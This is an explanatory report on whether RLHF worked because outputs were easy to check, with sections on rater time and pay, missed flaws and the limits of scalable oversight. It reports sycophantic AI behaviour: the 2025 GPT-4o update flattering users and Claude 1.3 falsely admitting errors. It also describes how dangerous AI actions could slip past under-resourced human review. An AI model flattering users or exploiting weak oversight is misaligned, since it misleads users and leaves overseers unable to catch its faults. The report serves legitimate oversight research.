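# Do checking costs undermine the claim that RLHF worked because its outputs were easy to verify?

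## What is the easy-verification explanation, and why do missed flaws trouble it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model by having people judge its outputs and adjusting the model towards what they judged better. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to turn language models, which are first trained to predict the next word in a text, into assistants that follow instructions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

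### The three steps

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rewrite a pancake recipe for four people so that it feeds ten. Every quantity has to be 2.5 times as large, so 200 grams of flour become 500 and two eggs become five. The model writes two answers. Answer A is warm and nicely laid out, with a tip about resting the batter, but it lists four eggs. Answer B is a bare list with every number right.

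In the first step, raters, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, compare the answers. Each recorded judgment ("A is better than B") is a label. A rater who multiplies the quantities through will find the egg mistake in a minute or two, but one who reads for a general impression will probably pick A. Developers need many labels, though fewer than one might guess. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts.

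In the second step, the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a score, r. The training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices, usually through this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 70 out of 100 raters pick recipe A, the friendly one with the missing egg, the best-fitting score for A is about 0.85 higher than the score for B, because ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. The labels don't show whether any rater checked the ingredients. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of short video clips, which took three to five seconds per comparison. Their formula allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random. This accounts for random mistakes, but not for a mistake that most raters share.

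The third step trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The reward model replaces the raters in this step because no company could ask a person about every answer. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. If few raters counted eggs, the score hardly depends on the number of eggs, so the chatbot gets better at warmth and layout but not at arithmetic.

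### Why easy checking looked like the reason for success

RLHF worked better than earlier thinking about AI alignment had suggested it would. People had worried that a system would optimize its reward without satisfying the people who set it. Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments and later led alignment research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, recalled in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that he had thought it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't really work. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

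According to the easy-verification explanation, RLHF worked because the models were less capable than the people judging them, so people could readily tell good outputs from bad ones and the reward stayed close to what they wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states an early version as an assumption, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." The paper leaves open whether "easier" means less labor, less effort or fewer insights, a distinction that becomes important later in this report. It makes an exception for yes-or-no questions, whose answers are no easier to check than to produce unless they come with an explanation.

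By 2022 Leike was calling the assumption a very general principle, and his optimism post collects evidence for it. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and firms judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

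That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree 62.5% of the time, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike also listed exceptions to the principle: forged signatures, encrypted files, food supplements that nobody can assess without a laboratory, and code that a reviewer must judge without running it because it may contain a trap. People disagree about how widely the principle applies, most directly the alignment researchers John Wentworth, who doubts it, and Paul Christiano, who defends it.

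Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the sharpest recent version of this explanation in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He was explaining why the future worries him, and he cited easy checking as the reason success so far should reassure people less than it does. He argued that overseeing a system less smart than humans "should not be that hard", because a person can read the transcript and establish whether the model did anything bad. With that ground truth, the developer can fix the problem, check again, and repeat. Overseeing a system smarter than its overseers is hard because this check fails, since the actions may be too complex to follow and the faults too subtle to spot.

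Hubinger judged that models at that time were still safely on the easy side of the line. He granted that some transcripts had become so long that people needed a model's help to get through them, but only because the model was "doing a lot of stuff", none of it beyond human understanding. Two months later, Leike took much the same position in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), writing that alignment was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced.

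### The objection from missed flaws

All of this concerns what people *could* establish if they looked. The trouble begins with what raters let through. Call a flaw detectable if an ordinary rater would find it, given enough time, the needed information and a reason to look. The objection then runs:

1. Models trained with RLHF kept detectable flaws.
2. Those flaws got through because raters did not look hard enough.
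3. A reward model learns from the judgments raters made, and judgments they could have made but didn't have no effect on it.
4. So either "easy to check" did not mean "checked", and the explanation has to say who did the checking and when, or ease of checking was never what did the work.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as inventing facts and giving long, hedging answers to simple questions. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic, a model that criticizes another model's answers, and ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again alongside the criticism. In 24% of those cases, they judged that the problem substantially lowered the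 answer's rating.

Premise 2 is shakier. When contractors in the same experiment took a second look without the critic's help, they marked down "flawless" answers to that degree only 6% of the time. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had already flagged.) So raters could confirm many flaws once something pointed to them, but they found few on an ordinary second reading. This could mean that ordinary readings are too hasty, or equally that finding a flaw is harder than confirming one, in which case it is a little unfair to say that the raters "did not look hard enough".

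An earlier OpenAI experiment leaves the same ambiguity. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that unaided raters criticized 54% of a model's answers, while raters with a critic's help criticized 78% in about the same time. They described the help as a way of making raters "more careful". Leike commented that perhaps the raters "aren't actually that careful", or perhaps even weak models are good at noticing stray flaws, but he did not choose between the two explanations.

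People also miss some flaws when they make a real effort. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who judged summaries in the Saunders study missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. McAleese and colleagues had contractors review short programs containing deliberately planted bugs. The contractors took a median of about fifty minutes each, but still caught far fewer bugs than the critics did. The researchers gave three reasons, in order of importance: the reviews were too short, the contractors didn't know particular software libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. Only the first is a lack of effort. Premise 2 is surely right about the eggs in the pancake recipe, but these experiments don't establish what share of all missed flaws it is right about.

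Premise 3 is hard to deny as a statement about reward models, but a defender of Hubinger could reply that his argument never required each rater to be careful, only that someone at the company could read a transcript, see that something was wrong, and correct the training. An episode from April 2025 fits this rather well. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the rollout finished on a Friday, that the problem was clear by Sunday, and that the company began withdrawing the update on Monday. People could see the flaw easily enough. But the company had not tested for it before launch, a training signal built on users' thumbs-up clicks had probably made it worse, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers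 had said that the model felt slightly off. On this account, easy checking explains why the flaw was repaired quickly, but it does not explain how a training signal could be good to begin with.

The remaining option is the more radical one in premise 4, that ease of checking contributed nothing to RLHF's success. Something else would then have to explain why careless labels produced decent models. One candidate is Leike's observation that language models already have a lot of knowledge about human preferences before RLHF, so training on the labels may only have had to elicit it.

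### Two readings of the missed flaws

People who agree that detectable flaws were missed because too little effort went into checking can still disagree about whether RLHF can fully solve the problem. In 2023, Casper and colleagues included support for both views. They classed raters' mistakes from "limited time, attention, or care" as a problem that better practice could address within RLHF, but they classed the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback as a fundamental limitation, which RLHF cannot fully overcome.

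On the budget view, flaws like the missed egg show only that developers spent too little on checking, and more spending will remove them. Leike put the training of InstructGPT at roughly 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and noted that this was few enough for people to label every episode by hand. At two careful minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year, which is a trivial expense for a company of OpenAI's size. Critics also help raters find more flaws in the same amount of time. Leike reported in January 2026 that a modest amount of targeted training data had brought one kind of misbehavior, in which a model acts against the people it works for, to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, although not fast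 enough to match the higher stakes. If oversight were already failing, one would expect models to become less aligned instead.

On the degradation view, the same missed egg is an early sign that oversight weakens as checking takes more time and effort relative to producing. This can happen even if models do not surpass human understanding. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had earlier defined it in terms of the time and effort that checking takes. In its example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot would ideally spend hours inspecting the result but in practice glances at the floor for visible dirt, so the training rewards a floor that looks clean at a glance. Hubinger's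 remark about long transcripts fits this view better than it fits his own conclusion, because volume alone can lead people to stop doing the reading themselves. By January 2026, according to Leike, Anthropic's model Claude was doing most of it.

The budget view's calculation also changes as outputs get longer. At the fifty minutes that McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent on one short program, 300,000 episodes would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year. This overstates the increase, because writing a full review takes longer than picking the better of two answers, but those programs were also far shorter than what models now write in a single session. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects human oversight to stay too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model. It expects the cheaper AI judges that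 replace human oversight to be less accurate than people and usually weaker than the systems they judge.

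## What does "easy to check" mean: possible, affordable, or cheaper than producing?

Hubinger thinks overseeing present models is not that hard because a person *can* read the transcript and work out whether anything went wrong. Leike's principle is about relative effort: judging an output takes less work than producing it. The rater with the pancake recipe, meanwhile, misses the eggs because the developer pays for only so many minutes. People call all of these "easy" or "not easy", and an argument that starts from one meaning can end up relying on another. There are at least four claims to keep apart:

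1. Possible: a checker would find the flaw, given unlimited time.
2. Affordable: a checker can find the flaw with the time or money available for that one output.
3. Cheaper than producing: finding the flaw costs less than producing a good output. The checking ratio (the cost of checking divided by the cost of producing) is then below one.
4. Cheap in absolute terms: finding the flaw takes an ordinary person a few minutes, whatever the output cost to produce.

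Each of the last three implies that finding the flaw is possible. Otherwise any of them can hold without the next.

Suppose a model writes a calendar program that fails on 29 February. A contractor who tests it for an hour will find the bug. If the developer can afford only five minutes of testing, the contractor will probably approve the program, so finding the bug is possible but not affordable.

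A comment under John Wentworth's essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) suggests a case where checking is affordable but costs more than producing. The task is to write down a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone who knows a few primes can multiply 101 by 103 and write 10,403 within a minute. A checker who sees only 10,403 has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and gets nowhere until the 26th prime, which is 101. By hand that takes perhaps five minutes. A budget of ten minutes covers it, but the check still costs several times as much as the answer did. (If the producer also hands over the two factors, the check takes seconds.)

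Peer review takes much less effort than producing the research, with a checking ratio of roughly 0.012 on Leike's figures for NeurIPS, but it still takes a lot of expert time. At 12 hours per review, a developer who wanted 50,000 such judgments would need 600,000 hours, or about 300 experts working for a year.

A check that is quick for one answer can still take too long to repeat for every answer. Counting the eggs takes two minutes, but if a chatbot gives 100 million answers, spending two minutes on each would take more than three million hours.

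The "affordable" sense matters most directly for RLHF, because the reward model learns only from what raters noticed in the time they had. Hubinger's remark about transcripts shows that finding the flaws is possible, and Leike's principle, where it holds, shows that checking takes less work than producing. Even if both are true, the reward model could still miss flaws that raters didn't have time to find.

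### Wentworth and Christiano on "easier"

Leike's evidence for his principle began with the belief that P ≠ NP. NP is roughly the class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Wentworth objected that this evidence is close to circular, because it shows that checking is easier than solving only among problems already selected for being easy to check, and doesn't show how common such problems are. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, since a program that prints "hello" is enough, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

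Paul Christiano answered in the comments that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. A customer who finds it hard to judge whether a program will stop can reject it and ask for another. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives might be 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller one.

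That works if the checker can tell which cases are doubtful. Wentworth was more worried about outputs that look fine, especially when an adversary is searching for ones that will fool the checker. He also thought everyday examples were a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work whose results they can judge. If that's right, the bias may get worse. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, expects AI to become much smarter at verifiable tasks, because those are much easier to solve. The successes people see would then come disproportionately from tasks with good checks.

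The two also disagreed about how good a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if making an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a "meaningful probability of being caught" was enough for delegating work to AI. Whether checking is easy therefore depends on how accurate the check must be, since catching 999 in 1,000 frauds is much harder than catching a third of them.

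Distinguishing between two kinds of task resolves some of the disagreement. If the task is to answer a given question, such as how many eggs the larger recipe needs, a checker can always work out the answer from scratch and compare it with the model's. Checking then takes little more work than producing, even in the worst case. (Another commenter gave a formal version of this argument for yes-or-no problems.) But if the task is to make something with a given property, redoing the work may not help. A programmer who can write a secure login page may still be unable to tell whether someone else's is secure. Wentworth used secure software as one of his examples, and Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software.

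Christiano solved this by applying his principle a second time. He thought security holes are hard to find mainly because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one in a single place, while a defender has to search everywhere. But once someone has pointed to a hole, confirming it is quite easy, so an AI can search for holes and a person can confirm them. McAleese and colleagues later tested roughly this division of labor with their critics. After looking at results from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behavior, Christiano reported that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

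Wentworth countered that a really hard counterexample would also be hard to recognize as one, so not having seen any was very weak evidence. Christiano reasonably replied that in some domains the truth comes out anyway. For example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. Another commenter made what seems a stronger objection, that a person who confirms every flaw a critic reports still can't conclude that no flaws remain, because the critic may have missed some.

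Wentworth came back to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He guessed that most of his differences with Christiano about AI came from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. If Wentworth picked a random thing in his house, such as the refrigerator or the flip-flops, and researched it in depth, he would expect to find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. In another of his examples, people bend their necks to see a badly placed screen without noticing, and by the time their necks hurt, the cause is no longer obvious. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have faults of this kind, because the people ordering it don't know what to look for.

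Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under the essay that Wentworth had the wrong claim, because "verification is easier than generation" does not mean "verification is easy". Shah said he didn't much care whether his refrigerator had flaws he hadn't noticed, unless Wentworth also argued that building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Christiano did not reply, but Mark Xu, who had worked with him at the Alignment Research Center, likewise denied that Christiano thought checking was generally easy. Xu said Christiano considers it hard, for instance, to verify whether someone is good at their job.

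Shah and Christiano defend the claim that checking takes fewer resources than producing, at least for most work people would want to delegate. Neither claims that checking takes few resources in absolute terms. In his 2022 essay, Wentworth denies that checking takes fewer resources than producing in general, but his refrigerator example supports a different point. He thinks in-depth research *would* find the refrigerator's faults, and such research would surely take fewer resources than designing and building one. He complains that buyers don't have the resources to research everything they own. One commenter wrote that finding the faults takes resources R, while a buyer has only a much smaller amount, r.

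Wentworth sometimes goes further and doubts that checking is possible at all. He says he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to recognize a correct proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, a problem that more time spent studying the refrigerator wouldn't solve.

Both sides can be right about the refrigerator. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task mainly needs to know whether checking the result will take less work than doing the task. Someone training a model on raters' judgments needs the raters to find the flaws in the minutes they have, and they may not, even when checking takes much less work than producing. On this point, Wentworth's household goods are a better comparison for hurried labels than Christiano's paper reviews, although Wentworth was predicting what research would find, not reporting survey results. He called his view very testable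 but said that testing it would take a lot of work, since somebody would have to research many different objects in depth.

He also said that a single important property that is hard to check is enough to cause a problem, and that he was not claiming most important properties are hard to check. If people need an AI system to have a property and can't tell whether it does, they can't safely outsource the work of giving it that property. When they try, they instead get the properties they can check.

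Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, describes something similar in university mathematics. For decades examiners tested whether students could carry out standard procedures, because these took little effort to mark, and treated the results as evidence of understanding, which took much more effort to assess. Some students learned to state the formal definition of a limit but could not use it. Osano also argues that some checks of AI-written mathematics take little, bounded effort, while others take nearly as much competence as doing the work. For the more demanding checks, redoing the problem may be the only independent check, and the checking ratio approaches one.

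### How much can a project spend on one action?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that the central problem is limited human time. AIs take many actions, and humans would eventually understand any particular one if they spent a great deal of time on it, but they can't spend that much time on each. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get better judgments for the same amount of human time. People usually explain the need for it by imagining an extremely powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for humans to understand, a situation Shlegeris thought was less central.

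He meant "understand" in a fairly modest sense. A discussion under the essay gives the example of an AI that fixes a bug in a codebase and submits its changes. To judge the changes, a reviewer needs to know their purpose, some of the surrounding code, and which tests the AI added, and can look through every step the AI took if necessary. The reviewer must be able to tell how good the fix is and whether it does any harm, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix.

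The argument depends on the difference between the budget for checking an ordinary action and the budget of the whole project. Suppose an AI project has $1 billion, reviewers cost $100 an hour, and the developer sets aside $10 million to judge a million actions. Each action then gets $10, which buys six minutes of review. If the developer spent the whole $1 billion on a single action, reviewers could study it for 10 million hours. Shlegeris was thinking of the first AIs capable of transforming the world, which he expected not to be that much smarter than humans. He found it very plausible that a dangerous action by such an AI would be too subtle to detect on an ordinary action's budget, but implausible that it would escape detection if the project spent its entire budget on that action.

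Shlegeris conceded that some actions could be so subtle that overseeing them would cost more than the whole project. For those actions, it makes no practical difference whether oversight is unaffordable or impossible.

Shlegeris accepts that finding the problem is possible in nearly every case that matters soon, but denies that it will be affordable. Hubinger worries about the point at which people can no longer understand what a model did, whereas Shlegeris thinks oversight can fail well before that. His claim is a judgment about plausibility, and he asked for experiments on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it, especially in areas such as auditing code for backdoors. Contractors who miss a bug after fifty minutes because they don't know a software library are not evidence against him, because a whole project's budget would also pay for someone who does.

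Shlegeris expected researchers to end up able to produce a few labels themselves, slowly and at some expense. He compared this to developing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Researchers can develop them, but each one takes quite a while. With labels this slow to produce, researchers can't quickly alternate between changing the model and checking its new outputs, as Hubinger's reassurance requires. The problem would ease if larger models learned more from each label, because developers could then buy fewer and better ones.

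More money also increases the number of judgments more easily than it speeds them up. Shlegeris distinguished throughput, the number of judgments of a given quality that a budget buys, from latency, the delay before a judgment arrives. Ten times as many reviewers can produce ten times as many judgments, but if each review takes two days, so does the wait for each judgment. When reviewers have to approve potentially catastrophic actions in advance, AI agents may sit idle. Delay also hurts training that continually updates the model, because by the time a label arrives, it describes the behavior of an older version.

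### A simple model of catching flaws

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose an output contains one flaw. Some flaws a given checker would never find, because the checker lacks the knowledge or doesn't realize that the thing is a flaw. Call the share that the checker *would* find with unlimited time m, the ceiling. Suppose also that for these findable flaws, each further minute of looking has the same chance of success, and that finding one takes τ minutes on average. The chance that a findable flaw is still undiscovered after t minutes is then e^(−t/τ), and the chance of catching a flaw is:

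d(t) = m(1 − e^(−t/τ))

With τ = 5 and a ceiling of m = 1, a checker catches 45% of flaws in three minutes and 95% in fifteen. With a ceiling of 0.6, the checker catches 27% and 57%. A three-minute check does poorly in both cases. The table adds a slower checker, with τ = 9.5, who could find every flaw given enough time.

| Checker | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everything eventually (m = 1, τ = 5) | 45% | 95% | almost 100% |
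| Never finds 40% of flaws (m = 0.6, τ = 5) | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Finds everything, but slowly (m = 1, τ = 9.5) | 27% | 79% | almost 100% |

After three minutes, the last two checkers have identical records. A developer who has paid only for three-minute checks can't tell whether these checkers need more time or would gain little from it. When t is much smaller than τ, d(t) is approximately (m/τ) × t, so the data determine only the ratio of m to τ, and halving the ceiling m looks the same as doubling the difficulty τ. To separate the two, the developer has to pay for some longer checks and see whether the catch rate keeps rising.

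Even then, a low ceiling can be hard to distinguish from a group of very slow flaws. Suppose 60% of flaws take five minutes to find on average and the other 40% take 500. A checker would catch about 58% in fifteen minutes and only about 64% in an hour, which looks a lot like a ceiling, but could catch 95% by spending a little over 17 hours on each output. For a developer who can pay for an hour at most, the slow flaws might as well be impossible to find, which is Shlegeris's concession on a smaller scale.

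The model also clarifies what earlier experiments leave open. People in the Saunders study missed critical errors even with no time limit. Their misses would suggest a ceiling below 0.5 if they kept looking until they could find nothing more, but people without a time limit often stop early. The reasons McAleese and colleagues gave for their contractors' misses correspond to different parts of the formula. Reviews that were too short mean a small t, bugs that were hard to find mean a large τ, and not knowing a software library either lowers m or, if the contractor can look the library up, raises τ.

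The formula doesn't account for checkers getting tired, or for the ten minutes they may need to spend reading a long output before they have any chance of finding a flaw. It also leaves out false alarms, where a checker reports a flaw that isn't there.

On the budget view, m is close to 1 for the flaws that RLHF left in, and τ is small enough that a developer can afford to make t several times τ, with about three times τ needed to catch 95% of findable flaws. On the degradation view, either τ is growing faster than the time developers can pay for per output, or m is falling because outputs increasingly contain flaws that raters would never find. Growth in τ alone can lower the catch rate. If a checker has m = 1 and a fixed budget of fifteen minutes, the catch rate drops from 95% to 78%, 53% and 31% as τ doubles from 5 minutes to 10, 20 and 40, even though every flaw remains detectable. Doubling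 the budget each time τ doubles restores the original rate, but a bigger budget won't restore it if m falls.

Supporters of the budget view can answer that developers can give raters a critic to help them. A critic could point raters to flaws sooner, which lowers τ, or to flaws they would otherwise never have found, which raises m. McAleese and colleagues compared second looks with and without a critic, but their comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

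## How much checking did raters do, and why did detectable flaws get through?

The formula d(t) assumes that a rater is looking for the flaw. The objection's second premise, that raters did not look hard enough, likewise treats the missing egg as a matter of effort. But an egg mistake that any rater could find can end up in the finished chatbot in at least six ways:

1. Too little time: the rater has ninety seconds and never gets to the ingredients.
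2. No incentive: the rater could take longer, but earns the same for a glance as for a careful check, so moves on to the next pair.
3. No instruction to look: the developer asks which answer the user would like better, and the rater takes this as a question about tone.
4. Missing information or expertise: the rater can't see the original recipe, or doesn't know how to scale one.
5. A reward model that learned the wrong thing from good labels: raters counted every egg and always chose the accurate recipe, but the accurate recipes also tended to be friendlier, so the reward model learned to score friendliness.
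6. A habit from before RLHF: the model already miscounted eggs, and none of the prompts in RLHF asked it to rescale a recipe.

Lack of effort explains missed flaws only when raters had too little time or no incentive to check carefully. If the guidelines left out an instruction, adding a line might fix the problem with almost no extra work. More careful checking would not help if the reward model learned the wrong pattern from correct labels.

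### What developers asked raters to do

For most of InstructGPT's training labels, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently, each rater would be right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But raters can also agree without checking, so the agreement rate is poor evidence about whether anyone checked.

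Anthropic's 2022 assistant project produced HH-RLHF, a public set of labels that researchers still study. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project asked crowdworkers to select the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. That instruction is sensible, but someone who asks a chatbot to rescale a recipe presumably wants to avoid doing the arithmetic, so a rater playing that person has no particular reason to do it either.

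Rating has since become a much larger business than it was when InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate, from someone who works with the raters, that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten outside firms. Google doesn't publish the number. If the estimate is roughly right, Google was paying for many hours of human judgment, though raters may have spent very little time on any single answer.

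Google gave the raters of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, a limited number of minutes per answer. For some answers, it expected them to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. Google told them in its guidelines, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check," according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. One of Google's training examples asked raters to judge Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. An ordinary person with enough time could look up the right dose, but a rater who skips a thorough check and misses a wrong dose has followed the guidelines, so it seems odd to blame the mistake on a lack of effort.

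In December 2024 Google also changed its rule on skipping prompts. Raters at GlobalLogic, one of its contractors, had been free to skip prompts that called for expertise they lacked, for example in coding or math. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance, under the new rule they were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better.

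A Google spokesperson replied that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters who don't know a subject can still give feedback on things like formatting. That is fair as long as Google keeps judgments about formatting separate from judgments about accuracy. Suppose a rater who knows no chemistry prefers a neat answer containing a dangerous mistake to a messy correct one. If only the preference goes into a reward model, without the note, it counts the same in training as a chemist's preference.

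Google also told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the episode is better evidence about how Google evaluated Gemini than about how it trained it. But if managers use the ratings to choose between versions, the ratings still affect which models people use. Either way, we can't tell from guidelines and complaints how many flaws raters missed.

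### Factual errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors raters overlook even when the guidelines tell them to look. Crowdworkers read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. They marked each one for seven kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes, and the guidelines asked them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

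They also varied the tone. A hidden instruction told the models to write some answers cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively and persuasively. Leaving aside answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups marked these shares of answers as containing a factual error:

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
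| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was about a fifth of the researchers' rate for ordinary answers and less than a tenth for assertive ones. The researchers read only about 60 answers in each of the experiment's five styles (the two not in the table used simple and complex language), so their percentages in the table are based on roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors. Those are too few to conclude that assertive answers contained more mistakes than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers' rates for both are so much lower than the researchers' that chance is an unlikely explanation.

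The workers' pay may explain why. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than two minutes and fifty seconds. In that time a worker had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, read both answers, and make fourteen yes-or-no judgments. Even if reading took no time, that left about twelve seconds per judgment, too little to look up much on Wikipedia. A worker who took ten minutes over a pair would have earned £3.60 an hour. So the workers were told to check and had access to the information, but had a strong financial reason not to.

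The workers were paying attention. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, and the workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though an answer's claims are just as true under the wrong prompt. The researchers suspect that people's first impression of an answer affects how they judge each error.

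Something similar may explain the effect of tone. The fee was the same for cautious and assertive pairs, so pay alone can't explain the difference. But a person with time to check only one or two claims will probably choose the ones that sound doubtful, and confident writing contains fewer of those. In the formula, confident wording raises τ, the average time to find the flaw. It influences most raters in the same direction, so the error is systematic, and adding more raters who work at the same speed won't cancel it out.

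Combining labels may also have discarded some errors that a rater found. Hosking and colleagues collected four judgments of each answer and took the majority, or the average if there was a tie. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of spotting a certain mistake, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four spots it, but the mistake gets an average score of only about 22%. Majority voting works well when raters disagree about taste, but a developer who combines labels this way can lose flaws that only one rater noticed.

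A separate group of workers gave each answer a single overall score from 1 to 5, which is closer to how developers collect training labels. Their instructions were to use whatever criteria they thought important, and didn't mention looking anything up. In the first round, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Part of that gap may come from the error labels, since labels that miss most factual errors make those errors look less important than they are.

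Workers who had first gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, and it suggests that telling raters what to look for changes their labels. However, these workers also earned twice as much per pair, so they presumably spent more time on each one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the extra time.

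### Flattering answers

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, was the best-known flaw of RLHF-trained assistants well before the GPT-4o episode of 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

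To find out whether human judgments reward this, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. For each one, five crowdworkers compared a paragraph that corrected it with a paragraph that endorsed it, making 1,330 comparisons in total. Workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the researchers had classed as harder.

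We can learn almost nothing about effort from these results, because the researchers told the workers not to check facts with outside sources. The researchers wanted to know how well people can oversee a model in fields where they are not experts. A worker who picked the wrong paragraph was missing information and probably wasn't lazy. The falsehoods were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and used a reward model's scores to select the best.

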